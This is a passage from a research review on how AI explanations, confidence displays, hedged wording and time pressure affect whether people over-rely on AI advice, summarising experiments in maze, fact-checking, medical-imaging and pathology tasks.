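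| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations accepted correct advice more often and recovered from more mistakes, much as with interface B in the earlier invented example. They were the only group more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time.

One likely reason is that the explanations covered every option. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two on how each of the four answers related to the argument. Students could therefore compare the reasons for different answers, much as Fok and Weld suggest showing the path to every exit. The explanations were also in words, like the questions. With a visual puzzle, students had to translate the written explanation back into shapes.

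The experiment can't confirm either account, because the tasks, the AI models and the quality of the explanations all changed together. Each group had only 20 students, all from science and engineering backgrounds. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy on the LSAT, so one of them may be a copying error. The advantage in accuracy is better supported, since in further tests the language model's explanations led to higher accuracy than each of the other displays.

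### Hard to solve and hard to judge

In a Munich experiment, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. This seems at first to contradict the maze results. The 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. An AI suggested a profession, and for about half of them it also highlighted the words that had most influenced its choice.

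The researchers measured how hard a biography was by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone picks the same profession and 1 if their picks are spread evenly over the five. One easy biography described an elementary school teacher whom the AI had labeled a professor. One hard biography described the founder of a center that used movement to help children with learning difficulties. She was a teacher according to the data, but the AI labeled her a psychologist.

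The table shows how often a typical participant chose the AI's wrong answer, based on the paper's statistical model.

| Biography | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard | 52% | 74% | 77% |

The differences between the last two columns are not significant at any single level of difficulty. The evidence that explanations helped more on easy decisions is fairly weak (p = .039) and comes from an analysis across all 14 biographies that the AI got wrong.

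The apparent contradiction comes from two meanings of "hard". A large maze takes a lot of work, but it has a definite answer that a highlighted path can show. A hard biography takes no more work than an easy one, but several answers seem plausible, and seeing which words influenced the AI doesn't show which is right. On an easy biography, readers have a good idea of the answer, so they can notice when the highlighted words don't support the AI's choice. Zhang and colleagues point out that medical images are often hard in the second sense, since a scan may be no more complex than usual but have a less obvious diagnosis.

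The easy biographies are also a problem for the cost-benefit account. People working alone almost never chose the wrong answer, so being right took little effort. Yet when the AI's prediction was wrong, people still followed it about a fifth of the time. Some may not have read the biography properly, since they earned only a penny for each correct answer, but others probably read it and let the AI change their minds.

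### Putting the evidence within reach

People can often check a factual claim by reading the documents behind it. In Kim's experiment with chatbot answers, links to sources helped, although most people never clicked on one. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting the documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict.

In the study, 208 people assessed eight claims, such as "a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build." For each claim, an AI gave a verdict of true or false, its level of certainty, and two documents that people could click to open. Half of its verdicts were wrong. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, a second saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw neither. For each claim, people decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

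| What people saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the level of certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People in all three groups were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 1. Written reasons did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts. Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. This suggests that people will check evidence if it takes little effort, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

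But written reasons also seemed to replace some of the checking. In the group without them, 83% of people opened all of the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Skipping documents may have been efficient, since the reasons quoted the relevant parts, but it would be dangerous if an AI quoted them selectively.

The study doesn't show how much the documents helped, because everyone could open them. People also had up to five minutes for each claim, and they could choose to do more research without having to do it. Someone with a real deadline might have used more of the wrong verdicts.

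### What makes an explanation checkable?

A checkable explanation gives people something to compare the answer with, and comparing takes less effort than doing the task from scratch. People could compare the answer with the walls in the maze task and with the documents in the fact-checking task. They also need enough knowledge to make the comparison. For example, a patient could read a medical paper that a chatbot cites and still be unable to tell whether it supports the recommended treatment.

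Rewriting an explanation more clearly doesn't necessarily make it checkable. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well readers could judge a language model's answers when they saw its reasoning. To avoid rewarding readers who accept everything, they sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a reader had judged it correctly without the reasoning. They gave each group equal weight when averaging readers' accuracy.

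By this measure, two methods helped, both of which added information that wasn't in the original reasoning. For mathematics, the model compared its solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, it added information from an outside fact-check. Changing the style of the reasoning didn't help, and neither did adding accurate expressions of confidence.

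Most of the readers in this study were other language models, so the results may not apply fully to people. Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students on mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. They could already check most answers by themselves, so the reasoning could not help them much.

The study also suggests that better models won't necessarily give explanations that are easier to check. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because readers found it harder to spot their mistakes. Training a model on people's preferences between answers may contribute to this by making its reasoning for wrong answers sound more convincing.

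Explanations can also include the case against the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, so that few could work out the answers themselves. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and the table includes four of the groups. The acceptance rates for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's other figures.

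| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that only this display really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the model's full reasoning made just as many correct judgments, and their d′, a measure of that ability, was about 0.58, compared with 0.54 for people who saw both sides. The main difference was that arguments against the answer made people more cautious, which could still be valuable where accepting a mistake has serious consequences.

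### Misleading explanations of X-rays

The cost-benefit account explains why people might ignore an explanation that takes too much effort to check. People who ignore it should do about as well as people who see only the prediction, as happened with the written directions for mazes. But the account doesn't explain why an explanation would make people accept more of the AI's mistakes while spending longer on each decision.

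In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) found this for some explanations of an AI's advice on chest X-rays. They asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to judge 80 X-rays each. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw some suggestions alone, some with a written explanation, some with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and some with both.

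When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only a written explanation than with only a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Yet they tended to prefer the written explanations. They also believed the AI with heat maps was less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had made them equally accurate.

The combination of text and heat map fits the idea of verifiability, since a doctor can compare the description with the highlighted area of the image. Participants spent about as long on each X-ray with both (43.1 seconds on average) as with text alone (42.8 seconds), compared with 36.0 seconds with no explanation. But none of the explanations significantly changed accuracy when right and wrong advice were counted together.

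Three radiologists had also rated how factually correct each explanation was. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but its written explanation was relatively accurate, participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. A description of a shadow on the lung can be true even if the disease the AI suggests didn't cause it. Doctors could confirm most of such an explanation against the X-ray and still accept the wrong diagnosis.

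## Does showing the AI's uncertainty help or add another burden?

A confidence figure is much quicker to read than an explanation, and it could alert a doctor to a wrong diagnosis even when the AI's reasoning looks sound. In most experiments, people relied less on advice when the AI seemed unsure. But their final decisions often didn't improve, because they became more cautious without getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Showing uncertainty usually added little work, except when people had to keep watching a display while doing something else.

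### What a useful confidence figure must do

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. If an AI attaches "60%" to 50 pieces of advice, about 30 of them should be right. To be useful, the figure also has to vary from case to case, and the user has to know what to do when it is low.

Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 45 of the 50 clear cases and 30 of the 50 doubtful ones. A user who works out the answers herself is right 80% of the time on both kinds, but this takes effort. She therefore accepts the advice when the AI's stated confidence is above 80%, and otherwise works out the answer herself.

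| Confidence shown | Clear cases right (of 50) | Doubtful cases right (of 50) | Total right | Cases she works out herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on clear cases, 60% on doubtful ones | 45 | 40 | 85 | 50 |
| 90% on every case | 45 | 30 | 75 | 0 |
| 75% on every case | 40 | 40 | 80 | 100 |

If the AI reports a calibrated 60% on the doubtful cases, she does the work and gets 40 right, but if it reports an overconfident 90%, she accepts the advice and gets 30 right. A constant 75% is calibrated overall, but it doesn't show her which cases to check. She also has to treat 60% as a reason to check, because if she rejected all the advice marked 60%, she would get only 20 of the doubtful cases right.

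She gains only if she is better than the AI at the doubtful cases. If she were right on only 60% of them, she would get no more answers right with the first display than by accepting everything. Overstating an AI's confidence can even help people who underrate it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which people made more accurate decisions when researchers presented AI models as more confident than they were. But inflated figures also hide the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

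Language models don't reliably produce calibrated confidence ratings. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely their answers were to be correct, and concluded that a model's reported confidence has more to do with its commitment to an answer than with whether the answer is right.

### An early test with calibrated figures

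In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. For each of 40 profiles, participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to use the AI's. Half of the participants saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were calibrated and chose equal numbers of profiles from each confidence level.

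When people didn't see the AI's confidence figures, they used its predictions about equally often at every level of confidence. Seeing the figures made them use its predictions much more often when its confidence was above 80%, but made little difference below that, so the figures mainly reassured people about the AI's confident predictions.

Showing the AI's uncertainty did not make participants' final predictions more accurate. Alone, participants were right 65% of the time, while the AI was right 75% of the time. They were less accurate than the AI even on the profiles where it was least confident, so relying on their own judgment in those cases would not have helped. When the AI was confident, they usually agreed with it already.

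In a second experiment, people saw a chart of how much each detail had contributed to the AI's prediction. Unlike the confidence figures, these explanations didn't lead people to rely more on the high-confidence predictions. But only nine people saw them, so this is weak evidence that explanations are less useful than confidence figures.

### Confidence compared with transparency

The University of Western Australia group tested both kinds of information together in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment with 131 students. Each student completed 200 missions of the vehicle task, 100 with a sparser display and 100 with a fuller one that showed how the Recommender had calculated each vehicle's scores. The Recommender was right on 75% of the missions.

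Sixty-seven of the students also saw a label on each recommendation, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate, since the Recommender was right on 45 of every 50 "highly confident" missions and 30 of every 50 "somewhat confident" ones.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Time for correct decisions (seconds) | Workload (of 10) |
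|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparser display | 86% | 28% | 1.81 | 11.7 | 4.5 |
| Fuller display | 91% | 27% | 2.15 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| No confidence labels | 88% | 27% | 1.99 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| Confidence labels | 89% | 28% | 1.98 | 11.1 | 4.3 |

The fuller display helped students tell right advice from wrong, decide faster and feel less mental load. As in the group's other experiments, students accepted more of the right advice but didn't reject more of the wrong advice. The confidence labels had no overall effect on any of these measures.

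Students did use the labels, though. They accepted 36% of the wrong advice and 91% of the right advice when it was labelled "highly confident", compared with 26% and 87% when it was labelled "somewhat confident". The "somewhat confident" label also slowed correct decisions from 10.3 to 12.0 seconds and raised workload from 4.2 to 4.5. The two labels appeared equally often, so these differences roughly cancelled out in the averages.

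One likely reason the labels didn't improve accuracy is that students were already checking most of the advice. Their acceptance rates imply that they got about 82% of the "somewhat confident" missions right, far more than the 60% they would have got by accepting everything. On the "highly confident" missions they got about 88% right, slightly less than the 90% from accepting everything. Students could therefore have gained little accuracy by using the labels better, but they could have saved time by not checking the "highly confident" recommendations.

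The researchers had also thought that a "somewhat confident" label might prompt students to look at the detailed charts when they most needed them. They found no sign of this. The fuller display was no more helpful with the labels than without them.

Confidence information may be more useful to people who are too busy to check everything. The researchers point to earlier experiments in which alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high", worked better than alarms with only two levels. Participants in those experiments were also doing a second task.

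They also discuss a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But low-confidence advice in that study was right 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. Some said they did, so they also rejected advice that was right. With the Recommender's 60% label, always rejecting the advice would have meant rejecting more right advice than wrong.

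### Displays that people have to watch

A driver has to look at a confidence display repeatedly to notice changes, which takes more attention than reading one figure beside a recommendation. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested such a display with 34 people in a driving simulator. Participants searched for targets on a tablet while an automated car drove through fog of varying thickness. One group also saw an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, which rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened and the car's sensors became less reliable. Near the end, the car prompted the driver to take over, with seven seconds left before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

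The heartbeat display led drivers to trust the car less in thick fog, when doubt was warranted, and the share of time they spent looking at the tablet fell by about 22 percentage points. Drivers without the display made no such adjustment. Drivers with the display also took over more safely. At the most dangerous moment, they were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others. All the drivers could see the fog, so the display may have helped by showing them that fog was a problem for the car.

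The heartbeat display also had drawbacks. Drivers who used it reported more effort, though not significantly more workload on other questions. They solved fewer tablet tasks even in clear weather, and shortly before the takeover they spent 12% of their time looking at the display. Many disliked having to keep checking it. Helldin's confidence display, by contrast, let drivers look away from the road for longer.

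A different design may reduce the burden. In a doctoral thesis, Kunze (2019) developed a display that people could follow with their peripheral vision. They looked at it less often than at the earlier visual display and reported less effort.

### Hedged answers from chatbots

A chatbot can express uncertainty by adding a few words to its answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Some had no AI, and others saw answers from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. In two of the groups with AI, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

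People were right 63.9% of the time when none of the AI's answers had hedges and 72.8% when half had first-person hedges. With impersonal hedges, they were right 67.9% of the time, which was not significantly better than with no hedges. All three groups took just over two minutes per question, so the hedges added no measurable time overall. People without the AI were faster and at least as accurate, at 74.2%.

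The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. For each group, the table compares the paper's estimates of how often people were right when answers were hedged and when they were not.

| Group and answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
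| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

People were less likely to accept an answer with a hedge, whether it was right or wrong, and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) did not clearly improve. But compared with people who never saw a hedge, both groups that did were better at rejecting wrong answers and no worse at accepting right ones. Since the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong, any real gain must have come from how people responded to them. In the first-person group, 34% said they relied on their own web search when an answer had a hedge, compared with 23% when it didn't. Seeing some hedges may also have made people more careful with the other answers.

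These estimates also show why a chatbot shouldn't hedge everything. A first-person hedge reduced acceptance of right answers by 3.0 points and of wrong answers by 8.4 points, so it would make people more accurate only if the answer had more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%. Both thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, but an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong is well below either, so hedging it would make people less accurate.

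First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system, lowering their average rating from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. These hedges may have been more persuasive because people were more likely to attribute the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, whereas with impersonal hedges they more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question. Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with real users.

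Small differences in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 responses. Even so, a developer who swapped "pretty sure" for "pretty confident", thinking them equivalent, could change people's reliance considerably.

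Matching words to probabilities requires evidence about how people read the words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used a model to write the same answers at several levels of confidence, then had people annotate the wording.

### Numbers, pictures, words and ranges

Few experiments have compared these formats directly. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from a language model, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single percentage and bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the model's claims with a percentage for each, and a fourth saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red.

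| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty display | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 |
| One figure for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| A figure for each claim | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. The differences in d′, calculated from the acceptance rates, are too uncertain to rank the formats. Shaded words made people agree with the model more often overall. The shading showed how likely the model was to choose each word, which isn't the same as how likely a claim is to be true. For example, a word might have a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, while the words in a false claim might all have high probabilities.

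The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers without making those answers more accurate. The diagram also seemed to replace some outside checking. People who saw it clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without a display. That could be dangerous, because models' uncertainty figures are often overconfident. The researchers used these figures without selecting them for quality, so better ones might have helped more.

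Highlighting can make people doubt too much as well as too little. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. In Khanna and colleagues' study, showing probabilities also made students give less weight to the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

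Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers came with a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence about how much sources agreed. People rated high-confidence answers as slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5). The effect did not depend significantly on whether the answer was right. The experiment did not measure whether people would have acted on the answers.

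Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed before their experiment preferred percentages to words because they seemed more exact, but people in the experiment trusted the chatbot slightly less with percentages than with simple labels. The interviewees also disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and one as a sign that the AI had already checked the answer. Someone who thinks "85% confident" means the AI has already checked its answer may see no need to check it themselves.

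Other studies of expressing certainty as a number also had discouraging results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that Bartlett and McCarley gave people advice on whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, and showed how certain the advice was as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage. None of these formats improved how people used the advice. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, showing probabilities seemed to help students recover from the AI's mistakes on visual puzzles, but it did not make students more accurate on LSAT questions.

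A range is useful when the advice is a quantity, such as a house price, because it shows how far off the estimate could be, but a yes-or-no diagnosis has no such range. The closest evidence is on quantile dot plots, which show a range of possible values as dots that each stand for an equal share of the probability. According to Kim and colleagues, a study of house valuation by Prabhudesai and colleagues found that these plots made people slow down and think more analytically. This takes more time, but it could be worthwhile if people slow down mainly for the estimates most likely to be wrong.

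## Are explanations still useful under time pressure?

Dot plots may help by slowing people down, but a doctor in a busy emergency department often doesn't have time to slow down. People in a hurry tend to rely more on advice, especially if they see it before working out their own answer. Explanations can still help them, although in one experiment much of the benefit disappeared under a time limit. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile also depends on what happens to the cases a slower user never reaches.

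### How a deadline changes the decision to check

On the cost-benefit account, people check advice when checking seems worth the effort. A deadline makes checking harder to justify, because time spent on one case is taken from the next. It can also force people to stop a check halfway through.

Someone who stops halfway may end up close to the AI's answer because of anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first answer one sees. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people start from that anchor and adjust away from it, usually too little. Adjusting takes time and effort, which suggests that hurried people stop sooner.

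An explanation could still help a hurried user if reading it is the quickest way to check the advice. But even an explanation she doesn't read slows her down, because it takes up space on the screen and she has to find the advice around it. If she spends 40 seconds on each case and an unread paragraph adds two seconds, she will finish about four fewer cases an hour.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether more time helps people reject wrong AI advice. They trained 47 people to predict whether a student would pass a class, based on ten details about the student, and told them that the AI was 85% accurate. Each person then made 36 predictions with the AI's answer on the screen, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had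 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had, so the extra time didn't just make them more skeptical in general.

Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring with a modified version of Bayes' rule. When there are two possible answers, the odds a person gives to the AI's answer are

(evidence in the case)^α × (AI's advice)^β × (prior belief)^γ

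Each ratio in brackets shows how strongly that item favors the AI's answer over the other answer. The exponents are all 1 for an unbiased person, and β is greater than 1 for someone anchored to the AI.

Suppose a student's details favor passing by 3 to 1, the AI's prediction favors failing by 2 to 1, and the user has no prior leaning. The odds of failing are 1/3 × 2 = 0.67, so the user rejects the AI's prediction. If β is 2, which raises the AI's 2 to 4, the odds are 1/3 × 4 = 1.33, and the user accepts it.

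But she would also accept it if β stayed at 1 and α fell to 0.5, which makes the odds about 1.15. That could happen if she ran out of time to read the student's details. The experiment can't separate this from anchoring, because nobody made 10-second predictions without the AI. Either way, a hurried user accepts more of the AI's mistakes.

### Prescribing medicine for aliens

The most detailed study of AI advice under time pressure is *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). Participants played doctors choosing one medicine for each of a series of sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. In one puzzle, an alien with brain fog counted as having low blood pressure, and an alien with low blood pressure, migraine, thirst and bloating could take tranquilizers.

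Some aliens had two acceptable medicines, and the better one addressed more of the symptoms. Participants scored a full point for the best medicine, half a point for an acceptable but inferior one, and nothing for a wrong one. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so it would have scored 70% alone. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, that led to the recommended medicine, and participants could check this against the rules.

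One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's advice and explanation together with the puzzle. A third had to answer first, then could change their answer after seeing the same advice and explanation. A fourth group was given one of these three arrangements at random for each puzzle.

The researchers created time pressure with two timers. One showed how much time was left in the session, and the other counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. The second timer turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, but people could still answer after that. Those who answered first got another 20 seconds on the timer to reconsider.

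In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without timers. Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or inferior.

| First experiment | Score, no timers | Seconds | Overreliance | Score, timers | Seconds | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 63 | – | 59% | 41 | – |
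| Advice first | 74% | 48 | 51% | 72% | 39 | 56% |
| Own answer first | 75% | 65 | 37% | 75% | 56 | 42% |
| Mixture | 70% | 61 | 59% | 65% | 44 | 65% |

Timers did not significantly increase overreliance among people who saw the advice first. But people who had experienced the timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, so their blocks without timers were a poor baseline for unhurried work.

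The second experiment fixed this by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute block, either with timers or without.

| Second experiment | Score, no timers | Seconds | Overreliance | Score, timers | Seconds | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |
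| Mixture | 73% | 76 | 50% | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Without timers, the three groups with AI were about equally fast and did not differ significantly in overreliance. With timers, people who saw the advice first were the fastest, but their overreliance rose from 41% to 59%, significantly more than in the other two groups.

Their scores barely fell, partly because the AI was usually right and partly because an inferior medicine still earned half a point. The AI also helped more under time pressure. People who saw its advice first outscored people without AI by 11 points when there were no timers and by 23 points when there were.

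The study doesn't show how much of this was due to the explanation, because nobody saw the advice without it. The advice alone might have increased overreliance as much or more. The explanation was also short and easy to check, unlike many of the paragraphs that chatbots write.

### Showing help only some of the time

To save a hurried user's time, a developer might show advice only when it seems most useful, but this could make the user rely on it more. Earlier research by Noti and Chen found that people relied on an AI's help more when they saw it less often, a pattern Swaroop and colleagues call the scarcity effect.

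The researchers found the same effect in their second experiment, but only without timers. When advice appeared with the puzzle, people who got it only on some puzzles overrelied on it significantly more than people who got it on every puzzle. They also answered faster, averaging 60 seconds instead of 76. With timers, the scarcity effect was not significant, perhaps because people were already relying heavily on the advice.

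In both experiments, people who overrelied on the AI more in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of the group with mixed help, these more reliant people scored 55% on hard puzzles with timers when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The less reliant people scored about the same either way. This suggests that seeing the advice first is particularly risky for more reliant people, so a system could in principle adapt to each user based on a few of their decisions.

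### It matters which step people have to rush

Time pressure can make people less likely to follow an AI's advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave participants spatial reasoning and counting tasks, and separately limited the time they had to reach their own answer and the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion. The effect of limiting time for the first step depended on the task. When participants had less time to weigh the AI's suggestion, they were more likely to stick to their own answers.

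This fits anchoring if people's own first answers can also act as anchors. A hurried person would then stay close to whichever answer came first, her own or the AI's, so a deadline imposed after she has answered could lead her to reject good advice.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) reports an exception. People also answered before seeing the AI's advice, but those who saw written explanations were more likely to abandon a correct answer for wrong advice with a time limit than without one.

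### Does the explanation itself still help?

Unlike Swaroop and colleagues, Haduong and Smith separated the explanation from the advice. They asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. About a third saw only the AI's answer, another third also saw highlighted words, and the rest saw a written explanation of under 50 words. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer, but for a third of the reviews they had to answer within 30 seconds to get the money.

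Without the time limit, written explanations made people more likely to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right, and more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. This is surprising because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify whichever answer the AI gave. Under the time limit, people with written explanations got significantly worse at both.

Across all the reviews, people with written explanations were still more accurate than the other two groups. Haduong and Smith don't report that comparison separately for the timed reviews, so it's unclear how much of the advantage remained under time pressure. In one of their statistical models, explanations were also associated with more overreliance, which is hard to reconcile with the benefit of the written ones.

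People used only about 20 of the 30 seconds they had for each timed review, so the timer seems to have made them rush more than they needed to. One participant admitted to going along with the AI on these reviews. But taking longer didn't necessarily help. When people stood to lose 80 cents for each wrong answer, they took 40% longer over their first answer, but their accuracy hardly changed.

The University of Western Australia group got a more encouraging result with its vehicle task. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared time limits of 25 and 12 seconds. The shorter limit was demanding, since people in the group's other experiments took about 11 to 18 seconds on average to reach a correct decision. With the 12-second limit, people used the advice less accurately and had a higher workload. The more transparent display improved accuracy but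 did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different types of explanation. The vehicle display did part of the calculation for people, whereas a written reason for calling a review fake gave them more to read and no quick way to check the answer.

A study of medical questions suggests that reading material can become less useful as time pressure increases. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, people answered 16 questions without help or a time limit, then tried again with a search tool for medical papers. The tool raised the share of correct answers by 29 percentage points when time pressure was low, 20 points when it was medium and 10 points when it was high. It was a search tool rather than an AI adviser, but people had to find and read evidence to benefit from it, much as they do when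 a chatbot links to sources.

### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

Most of these participants were not professionals. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue, first without help and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate.

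Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the experiment, reports that the image blurred after three-quarters of that time, though people could still answer afterward. The AI's estimate always came with an explanation showing one typical tumor cell and one typical normal cell.

| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
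|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Correct judgments overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The reliance score is 0 if the expert repeats her first estimate and 1 if she adopts the AI's. Someone who first says 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The countdown significantly increased this score, but the experts still made smaller errors on average with the AI's help than they had alone.

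The researchers counted a judgment as overturned when an expert's estimate moved from the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells for a common DNA test, to the wrong side after wrong advice. The countdown didn't change how often this happened. The errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, but there were only 19 cases in each condition, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since an expert's estimates can vary from one week to the next and no group repeated the task without AI.

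A third paper on the experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), reports that experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI. It also notes that some earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure, while others found less. The experiment's strict time limit differed from ordinary hospital work, where the pressure usually comes from a backlog of cases rather than a countdown on each one.

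### What happens to the cases nobody reaches?

When many cases are waiting, which display is better depends on more than average accuracy per case. Suppose a user has one hour and 90 cases. With prediction-only advice, she takes 40 seconds a case and is right 80% of the time, so she finishes all 90 and gets 72 right and 18 wrong. With an explanation, she takes 60 seconds a case and is right 85% of the time, so she finishes 60, gets 51 right and 9 wrong, and leaves 30 untouched.

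The explanation halves the number of mistakes but costs 21 correct decisions. Which display is better depends on the 30 remaining cases.

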